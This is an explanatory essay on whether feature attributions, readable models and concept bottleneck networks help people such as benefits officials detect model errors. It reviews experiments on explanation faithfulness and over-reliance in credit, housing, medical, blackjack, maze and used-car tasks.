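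It is hard to measure how faithful an explanation is to the network, because in most real applications nobody knows the true importance of each feature. A common substitute is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the output changes, but Adebayo and colleagues cite evidence that such tests rank explanation methods inconsistently. Researchers can also plant a fault in a network, so that they know what a faithful explanation should show. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a network with a planted spurious correlation to check its own faithfulness tests, and both ranked a smoothed and squared variant of Integrated Gradients above the original. An agency could plant a fault in a copy of its own model, though a method that reveals one planted fault may miss another. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, so an agency should not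 rely only on those that its supplier provides.

### What a share cannot settle

Better testing would not remove every difficulty. Bilodeau and colleagues proved their limit for any attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the shares and the baseline add up to the score, as described earlier. A method is linear if each feature gets the share it would have had alone whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features.

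The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to follow different straight-line segments in different places, as ordinary neural networks are. Linear models, which are plain weighted sums, lack this flexibility, and most attribution methods do describe them correctly.

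A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the feature is the size of an income mismatch, the claimant's mismatch is £500, and the baseline is £0. Three networks give these scores:

| Network | £0 | £400 | £500 | £600 | Share of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |

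When there is only one feature, its share must equal the score at £500 minus the score at £0. The mismatch therefore has the same share in A and B, but a slightly larger mismatch raises the score in A and lowers it in B. A and C behave identically between £400 and £600, but in C the share is zero. An auditor who took a share of 0.30 to mean that a bigger mismatch raises the score would be right about A but wrong about B. It would also be wrong to conclude from the share of zero that the mismatch makes no difference in C.

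The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any rule that infers the model's local behaviour from the shares alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

For an auditor checking whether the score is falling, sensitivity is the chance of recognising a model in which it is falling, and specificity is the chance of correctly clearing a model in which it is not. The auditor would do equally well by ignoring the shares and tossing a coin. Each rate is for the worst model that fits its description, so the theorem alone does not show how often the shares mislead in practice.

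Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For a family of simple one-feature curves, they proved that the sign of the share contradicts the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals, and tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

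*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features form a single correlated group. It proposes giving shares to groups of features rather than to individual features. For example, a benefits office might treat hours worked and monthly earnings as one group.

An auditor can instead test the model by running it repeatedly, but this can take many runs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the auditor knows a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs will detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This is realistic for an auditor with access to the model, but someone still has to choose the ten features, so it does not help with a fault that nobody has thought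 of.

### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

In February 2026, about 50 researchers from universities and technology companies argued in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the whole approach had failed (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Many post-hoc explanations rely on a simpler second model. The researchers argue that if this model matched the original completely, people could read the original and would need no explanation. If it does not match, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. They add that an accurate account has too much detail for most users, and simplifying it leaves out what the network does.

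They would rather have experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. They compare such systems to paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades on the basis of clinical testing, although its mechanism is still not fully understood. For a benefits model, experts would check claims against documents, including claims the model did not flag.

Afroogh and colleagues criticise post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, a narrower target than their title suggests. They exempt readable models and accept that explanation tools can help developers debug.

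The dilemma also proves less than the paper claims. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. The statement "without the income mismatch, this claim would score 0.20" leaves out nearly everything about a network, but anyone with access can confirm it by running the network again. The paper's own glossary treats completeness and faithfulness as separate properties, and a user with a specific question may need only faithfulness.

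Martens and colleagues took a milder position in 2025. They accept that explanations can mislead and do harm, but they blame a poor fit between an explanation and its user, purpose and setting, and think explanations can still be vital. The experiments with known faults support this view, since attributions exposed the skies and bamboo forests. For faults that nobody suspects, the evidence supports the call to test outputs, because checking enough claims against documents can show that a model is wrong even if no one has guessed why.

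### Inspecting the network itself

Researchers can also examine what happens between a network's input and its output. Afroogh and colleagues support this work, which they distinguish from explanations for users. In one branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify how individual neurons and layers work together to produce an output. TCAV, the concept method in the 2022 experiments, is a simpler form of inspection. The tester collects examples of a concept, such as images with stripes, and finds the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes them from other images. TCAV then measures how often strengthening that pattern would push the network towards a given output. In the experiments, it revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes and raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only medically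 relevant concepts, not the planted signal, the faulty network looked no different from the sound one.

Finding faults with these explanations is work for developers and auditors. They need access to the network's internal numbers, a collection of examples for each concept and enough expertise to interpret the result. A caseworker usually has none of these. The result also describes how the network treats a whole class of cases. If an auditor finds that the network responds to grey paper, the agency can retrain or withdraw it, but the caseworker would still have to establish whether a particular claimant was overpaid.

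## Are models that people can read easier to check?

People checking a readable model rarely have to ask whether an explanation is faithful to it, and they don't have to pick a baseline or choose between explanations that disagree. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that organisations should build readable models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of explaining opaque ones.

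### Rudin's argument

"Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a perfect explanation would be the model itself. Afroogh and colleagues later repeated the point. The argument is weak against a statement about one output but stronger against an explanation that imitates a whole model. An imitation that gives the same output as the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

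A model that closely imitates another may still use different features. The newsroom ProPublica fitted a weighted sum of defendants' characteristics, including race, to their COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that race is correlated with both, and that COMPAS does not appear to be a weighted sum, so ProPublica's formula could give race a weight even if COMPAS never used it. The company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so outsiders can't check directly whether it uses race.

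Rudin presents a complete model that software learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information, yet the two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on the Broward County data.

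The software, called CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

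Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones on tables of data with meaningful features, the kind of data most benefit models use. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data. Rudin had not met a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, although this is only one researcher's experience. She also accepts that readable models take more work and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them.

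Rudin suggests banning opaque models from some high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. An agency might object that people would game a model they could read, and DWP gives a similar reason for keeping some of its criteria confidential. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score should mean becoming a better credit risk. This argument applies better to lending than to fraud detection, because someone who learns which claims a benefits office checks can stay below the threshold for a check without becoming more honest.

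### Which errors a reader could see

Short models need fewer inputs, so there are fewer entries to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Officials still need to compare the entries with original records, such as payslips, to find the mistakes that remain.

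Readability should help most when a model puts too much weight on one feature or leaves out a relevant fact. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. She argues that if they could read the model, they would see at once that it leaves out the seriousness of the offence.

A wrong training target is harder to see. A reader can see that the Florida list predicts arrests, but the list doesn't show how the police chose whom to arrest. It also shows that young men and young women are treated differently, without showing whether its predictions are wrong more often for one group.

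Rudin also describes a neural network that judged X-rays partly by the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. She claims that a readable model, or even an explanation, would have exposed the problem. Adebayo and colleagues' later experiments with a hospital tag suggest that she is too optimistic about explanations. A readable model would expose the problem only if people noticed it, and several researchers have tested whether people notice such problems.

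### Seeing the weights: flats in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers in the United States. These lay people estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. One group had no model. The others had a model that calculated the price as a weighted sum of either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or all eight. For each version, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the resulting price. The researchers constrained the two versions to give the same rounded prices for almost all the flats, so that differences in behaviour would come from the presentation.

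Participants practised on ten flats, learning what each had sold for, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The researchers had invented the last flat so that the model would overvalue it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two surplus bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000.

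People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-feature version, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country.

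The test also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People without any model gave the best estimates for this flat. Those with an opaque model did worse, and those who saw the weights did worst.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and that people found it harder to depart from the model's price when they had just worked it out themselves. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers stopped asking participants to guess the model's price and warned half of them that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the weights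 again corrected the model less. The warning removed this difference and improved estimates overall.

An agency could copy both remedies by asking officials for their own view of a claim before showing them the score, and by having software mark unusual cases. But this software would miss errors that look ordinary, such as the false record giving the woman in the shop an income of £2,100 a month.

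The researchers easily found the model's flaw by reading its weights. They saw that it would overvalue bathrooms and designed a flat to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. So the weights helped the researchers look for a fault, even though they hindered people who were trying to price one flat. An auditor, who is also looking for faults, could check a readable welfare model such as Amsterdam's in the same way before any caseworker used it.

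### Five credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (2025), by Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, reports a trial for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. In the trial, 8,860 UK adults from an online panel played the part of credit card applicants. Each judged the same five decisions and chose whether to accept or challenge them, a choice that the flat experiments did not include. Participants knew that an algorithm had assisted the lender and could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

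The researchers built a small decision tree from the regulator's credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Of the five decisions, one was a correct acceptance, one a correct refusal and three were wrong refusals. The wrong refusals each had a different cause:

- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed that there had never been one.
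- The tree refused an applicant on £180,000 a year, who was using only 11% of the available credit, purely because of debt collection accounts.
- The tree never took account of another applicant's income, which was £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations at random. The plain list showed all the data available to the algorithm, along with each item's source and its average for past applicants, and noted that the algorithm did not always use everything. The feature explanation showed only the data the tree had used, how important each item was and whether it helped or hurt the application. A combined version added averages and sources to the feature explanation. The fullest version also gave the exact rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the wording. For the correct acceptance, the rule was to accept if the numbers of debt collection accounts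 and of late payments in the last 24 months were both below 0.5, which in practice means zero.

The table gives the percentage of people with the plain list who judged each decision correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored. For the three wrong refusals, the percentage is the error-detection rate.

| Decision | Plain list | Features | Combined | Combined plus exact rule |
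|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant fact ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

All the changes were statistically significant except those for the two correct decisions and the effect of the fullest version on wrong input data. Almost everyone caught the false debt collection account, whichever explanation they had, because they could compare it with the profile. To catch the other wrong refusals, people had to judge whether the tree's reasoning made sense, and fuller explanations made them worse at this. Of those shown the exact rule, 69% accepted the refusal of the applicant on £280,000, compared with 49% of those shown the plain list.

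These figures compare each full explanation with the plain list. To isolate the effect of the rule, Belton and colleagues compared the last two columns. Adding the rule cut detection of over-reliance from 71% to 59%, but cut detection of the ignored fact only from 36% to 31%. Most of the fall in detection of the ignored fact therefore occurred even without the rule.

One possible reason is the layout. The plain list put the applicant's income next to the average of about £43,000. The other explanations listed only what the tree had used, so the income appeared in the profile but not in the explanation. This result fits poorly with Rudin's example of the judge, in which she expected a reader of the model to notice that the seriousness of the offence was missing. People in the trial were less likely to object to a missing fact when the explanation showed only what the model had used. An agency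 could try adding a line that names the important facts the model ignores, though the trial did not test this.

People liked the fuller explanations better. The share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision was 72% with the plain list and 4 to 6 points higher with the fuller explanations. The share who thought they had enough information was 62% with the plain list and 12 to 16 points higher with the others. People given fuller explanations also learned more about the model. More than four-fifths could name its most important feature, compared with two-thirds of people with the plain list. An agency that tested these explanations with a satisfaction survey, or even a quiz about the model, could therefore have chosen the version that helped people catch the fewest mistakes.

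### Why the rule may have misled people

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, one of which is that people spot errors more easily when they have less to read. In this trial, the feature explanations had fewer rows than the plain list, which could explain the small improvement in catching wrong data. If so, the advantage might disappear with a model that used more features.

An account of the model's reasoning can also lead people to check whether the model followed its own logic instead of whether that logic is good. A benefits office might use the rule "refer the claim if the incomes differ and the claimant has recently moved". An official who checks a claimant's record against the rule may find that the incomes differ and that she has moved. This confirms that the rule was followed, but it doesn't show whether her payments were correct.

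The second hypothesis fits the larger effects better. If the amount of reading were the whole problem, the plain list, with its extra rows, should not have done best on ignored facts and over-reliance. But the researchers did not design the trial to test either mechanism, and they present both as speculation.

The trial has other limits. The participants were consumers judging invented applications, and they could not consult a file or telephone anyone. The tree was much simpler than a real lending model. Each kind of error appeared only once, so some of the differences may come from the particular applicant rather than the kind of error. The researchers labelled decisions right or wrong using their own predictions of missed payments, not actual repayments. Because every group received some explanation, the trial shows that some explanations worked worse than a plain list of data, but not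 that they worked worse than no explanation. A Dutch experiment with readable rules for immigration decisions comes closer to the work of a public body.

### Neural networks with a readable middle

For images and scanned documents, a short rule list is seldom an option. A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to make part of a neural network readable by splitting its calculation into two steps:

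c = g(x), then y = f(c)

The function g first turns the input x, such as a photograph, into values c for concepts that people have named in advance. The function f then computes the output y from those values alone. For a photograph of skin, the concepts might be "plaque" and "scale", each with a value between 0 for absent and 1 for present. Anyone who disagrees with a value can change it, and the software recalculates the output.

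Suppose a benefits office used such a network to sort scanned letters, with "reports a change in hours" as one of its concepts. If a letter plainly reported new hours but the value for that concept was 0.1, an official could change the value to 1 and see whether the network still marked the claim for review. But g is opaque, so the official could not tell why it gave the wrong value. The second step, f, may also be hard to read, since it can be a small neural network.

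The values can also carry information that their names do not suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. For example, a network trained to make accurate final outputs may learn to give "reports a change in hours" a value of 0.93 on pages from the branch whose scanner turns them greyish, and 0.99 on white pages. A reader would take both values to mean that the letter reports new hours, but f uses the difference as a sign of risk. Developers can look for leakage by rounding every value to 0 or 1 and checking how much accuracy the model loses. A loss does not prove leakage, because 0.93 may instead reflect uncertainty about a badly written letter.

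Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested how people work with these models. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs. Seven of the twelve participants changed some concept values. On the photographs where they did so, their diagnosis matched the model's original output 66% of the time, compared with 82% where nobody changed anything.

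Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the values helped doctors trust the model about as much as they should. But a doctor who already doubted an output had more reason to change the values, so the doubt may have come first. Doctors who changed values got 78.6% of the diagnoses right, and those who didn't got 78.0%. Since every doctor had the model's help, the study does not show how well they would have done without it.

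The researchers also had 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand. One version recommended the right move 98.9% of the time. The researchers had trained the other on different designs for the aces and sevens, so that it misread some cards and was right only 81.3% of the time.

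With the accurate model, players who saw only the recommendation chose the best move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who also saw the concepts. With the faulty model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the improvement was just statistically significant, with about 13 people in each group. Blackjack suits this kind of explanation unusually well, because players can count the cards themselves and see if the model has the total wrong. An official can similarly check an income against a payslip, but can't check a concept such as "unstable circumstances" this way.

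Letting people change the values brought no significant further improvement. In most groups, their changes made the concepts more accurate but usually didn't improve the model's final outputs, except in the faulty blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that the networks gave the concepts different importance than people did. Leakage could produce the same pattern, because a person who corrects a value also erases any other information it carried. The study measured accuracy and agreement with the model, not how often people detected errors.

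### Staff who overruled good advice

In the flat and credit experiments, people who could read the model tended to accept too many of its mistakes. Employees of a fashion company made the opposite error and rejected too many of its correct recommendations. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) describe this in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Their field experiment involved staff who decided, as part of their normal work, how many of each product to send to the company's shops. The staff were not civil servants.

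*Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, by Brown, describes how staff at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, responded to recommendations from two algorithms. For half of the decisions, the recommendations came from an algorithm staff could read, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model staff could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Staff accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations.

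In interviews, staff said that when the readable algorithm recommended something surprising, they worked out a story about how the sales figures had led to the recommendation, decided that the algorithm had missed something and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

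The algorithms differed in more than readability. They used different data, and staff knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque one. The researchers attribute its higher acceptance to the combination of that involvement and the difficulty of questioning it. The experiment therefore can't show how much readability contributed on its own.

Still, the interviews describe a risk that would be familiar to staff in a benefits office. An official who can read the rule may reason that the woman moved because her landlord sold the flat, decide that the flag is wrong and clear the claim. But she may have been overpaid even if that is why she moved. If the office counted only how often officials overruled the model, clearing her claim would look like careful checking.

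## Do explanations make people reject wrong advice more often?

Explanations can help officials make more correct decisions even while they catch fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, officials accept 64 of the right outputs and reject 10 of the wrong ones, so they make 74 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right outputs and reject 6 of the wrong ones, so they make 78 correct decisions.

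| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 78 |

With explanations, the officials make four more correct decisions, but the share of errors they detect falls from 50% to 30%. An agency that measured only accuracy would consider the explanations a success. Its accuracy would be even higher if it accepted every output without review, which would give 80 correct decisions but catch no errors.

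If a share *p* of the outputs is right, and officials accept a share *a* of the right outputs and *w* of the wrong ones, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

When most outputs are right, the first term counts for more. With *p* at 0.8, one extra percentage point of acceptance for right outputs makes up for four extra points for wrong ones. With a weaker model, where only 60 of every 100 flags are right, as with the claims that score 0.60, the same officials' correct decisions would fall from 68 to 66. An experiment that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation helped people find errors.

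### Following right and wrong advice more often

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), reports both acceptance rates. The researchers asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had all bought or assessed used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. For each of 16 cars, they saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, a language model. Half of the participants also read the model's reasons. Three car experts had established the correct answers, and the researchers selected the cars so that the model's verdict was correct for three-quarters of them.

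People who read the reasons followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for people who did not, and the difference was statistically significant. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%. This difference was not significant (p = 0.515), and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 40% to about 32% or a rise to about 44%. The reasons are therefore unlikely to have greatly improved error detection, but they may have helped a little, made no difference or done some harm.

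Overall, the reasons added about three percentage points to the share of correct decisions. But no group was right more than 67% of the time, and participants would have reached 75% by accepting every verdict. More than two-thirds of the verdicts they overrode were right.

Mishra and colleagues also showed half of the participants two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. These participants overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, significantly less often than the other participants (41.9%). The extra verdicts changed people's behaviour when the two agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was no more accurate in those cases. When the verdicts conflicted, participants mostly ignored the conflict. An official who sees two risk indicators agree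 could be similarly reassured, even if both rely on the same wrong income record.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a similar pattern with other tasks. They noted that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used models far better than the participants. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the model and 75% for people with the model's help. An explanation could improve results in such a study just by persuading people to defer to the model.

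To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers in the United States, who either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. One group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, a number estimating how likely the recommendation was to be right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME identified as supporting the recommendation. For the logic questions, a researcher had written a short argument for each answer.

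Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it made them less accurate when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews each participant read, so even a large change in accuracy on those eight would have little effect on the average.

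The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw the highlighted words did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence figure. People working alone would not have made most of these mistakes, and participants learned after every review whether they had answered correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants therefore noticed the model's mistakes and began to rely on it less. A benefits official who accepts a wrong flag may never find out that it was wrong, so has little chance to learn this way.

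The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical when the model's confidence was low, by having the software highlight the evidence for the opposite answer as well. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then work out the right answer. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the model's reasoning. In a sample of comments from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them for this.

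*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, tested explanations on the kind of data that risk models use. In the experiment, 300 online workers read short descriptions and predicted either whether a defendant had reoffended or whether a person had a high income. Some had no help, some saw only a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction and a rule that was enough to produce it almost regardless of the person's other details. Participants could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, but seeing the rule did not significantly change how well they could do this. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

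The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors is thinner. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad map, one of the saliency maps from the dog-breed experiments. The improvement from adding the map was not significant, and overall accuracy does not measure how many of the model's mistakes the surgeons caught. According to *An Exploratory Study*, clinicians in a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues became significantly less accurate, despite their expertise, when they worked with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against elderly and obese patients, among others.

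### What the pooled results measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which helps when each is too small to detect a modest effect. Schemmer and colleagues published one on explanations in 2022. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, help from AI improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions had no further effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. About half of the experiments included an explanation, but Guo and colleagues point out that the explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

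The same team's next analysis looks more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this advantage was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

That finding does not show that explanations helped people catch mistakes. The comparison is with people who had no AI, and people who accept more advice from a system that is usually right will do better than they would alone. The pooled results also mix accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and creative quality. Experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. Their check of the AI agents covered only 30 papers at each stage.

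Far fewer experiments separate right advice from wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty of these used novices, so the review offers very little evidence about trained officials. The studies tested many kinds of help, not only explanations. Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no clear effect.

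### When checking is easier than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from experiments with mazes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. Someone who receives a recommendation can accept it, check it or do the task alone. If checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments had this problem. For example, reading an explanation of an answer about a passage of text can take as much effort as reading the passage.

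Five studies tested the idea with a total of 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. The easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Some groups also saw the AI's route through the maze highlighted. If the recommended exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

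In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes. In hard mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits and got more answers right than people who saw only the recommendation. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a large maze, while a small maze takes little effort either way.

The form of the explanation mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. In the second study, participants read the route as a list of directions, such as "left, left, up", which they had to follow square by square. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. A third, exploratory study made wrong routes easier to spot by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

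Higher rewards also led people to accept fewer wrong exits in the fourth study, where 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly. The time allowed for each claim could matter similarly in a benefits office, because an official with five minutes per claim has a strong reason to accept the flag, whatever explanation comes with it.

These results show that over-reliance is not inevitable, but mazes are unusually suited to explanation. People can confirm the AI's exit by checking that the highlighted route reaches it without crossing a wall, and if the route does cross one, they know the AI's reasoning has failed. A feature attribution doesn't let an official check an overpayment in this way, because the shares are the same whether the income record is correct or incorrect. A screen that placed the employer's figure of £2,100 beside the woman's payslip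 for £1,200 would be closer to the highlighted route, because the official could see the conflict without searching the file.

The researchers also knew which recommendations were wrong, and they needed to know this to draw the blue line. They drew the routes so that every mistake was visible. Software in a benefits office can't mark the model's mistakes like that, because its programmers would first need to know the right answers.

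Another option is to make people think harder, for example by delaying the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such techniques led people to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

### How much an explanation could add

In the reanalysis that Guo and colleagues made of two earlier experiments, explanations improved decisions in one and hardly changed them in the other. The researchers explain the difference by calculating how much room for improvement each task offered. They compare three quantities:

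potential value = R(case) − R(nothing)

value beyond human judgement = R(case) − R(human decision)

observed value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the best average score the ideal reader described earlier could achieve with the information in brackets, where "nothing" means knowing only how common each outcome is. B is the average score real people achieve.

Of the claims that score 0.60, 60 in every 100 contain an overpayment, so someone who upheld every flag without opening a file would be right 60% of the time. If a perfect reading of the file would give the right answer for 90% of these claims, the potential value is 30 percentage points. But if officials' own decisions are already right 85% of the time, only 5 of those points remain. Even the best explanation drawn from the same file can't add more than that.

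In one of the reanalysed experiments, people judged fake hotel reviews badly without explanations and used little of the information in the text, so they had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. The other was Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer and book reviews. Most people can tell whether a review is favourable, and the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The observed changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1.

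Another group in the hotel experiment saw highlights on random words. Their accuracy rose by 7 points, although random highlights contain no information about the review. Much of the benefit from the real highlights may therefore not have come from their content. Plausibly, any highlighting made the model look more credible, and people gained by deferring to a model that was much more accurate than they were. If so, the 10-point improvement could have come with more over-reliance, as in the invented example of the 100 outputs.

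The same reasoning helps to explain the maze results. The answer is always in the maze, but people may not put in the effort to find it when the maze is large. An explanation therefore has plenty of room to help, and a highlighted route gives people the missing information in a form they can easily use. With used cars, the model's reasons came from the same photographs and technical details that participants could examine themselves. Participants could not use those reasons to confirm the price, as they could follow a route to confirm that it reached the exit, and the reasons mostly made them more willing to agree with the model.

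Explanations can help only if officials' decisions have room for improvement, and even then they may not help. How much room there is depends on what officials already do. If they skip most of the file because they are short of time, an explanation could add a great deal. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first. A benefits office could give officials a set of claims that other staff had already checked in full, and record which errors the officials missed. It could then design an explanation to help officials find those errors.

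### Explanations that people leave unread

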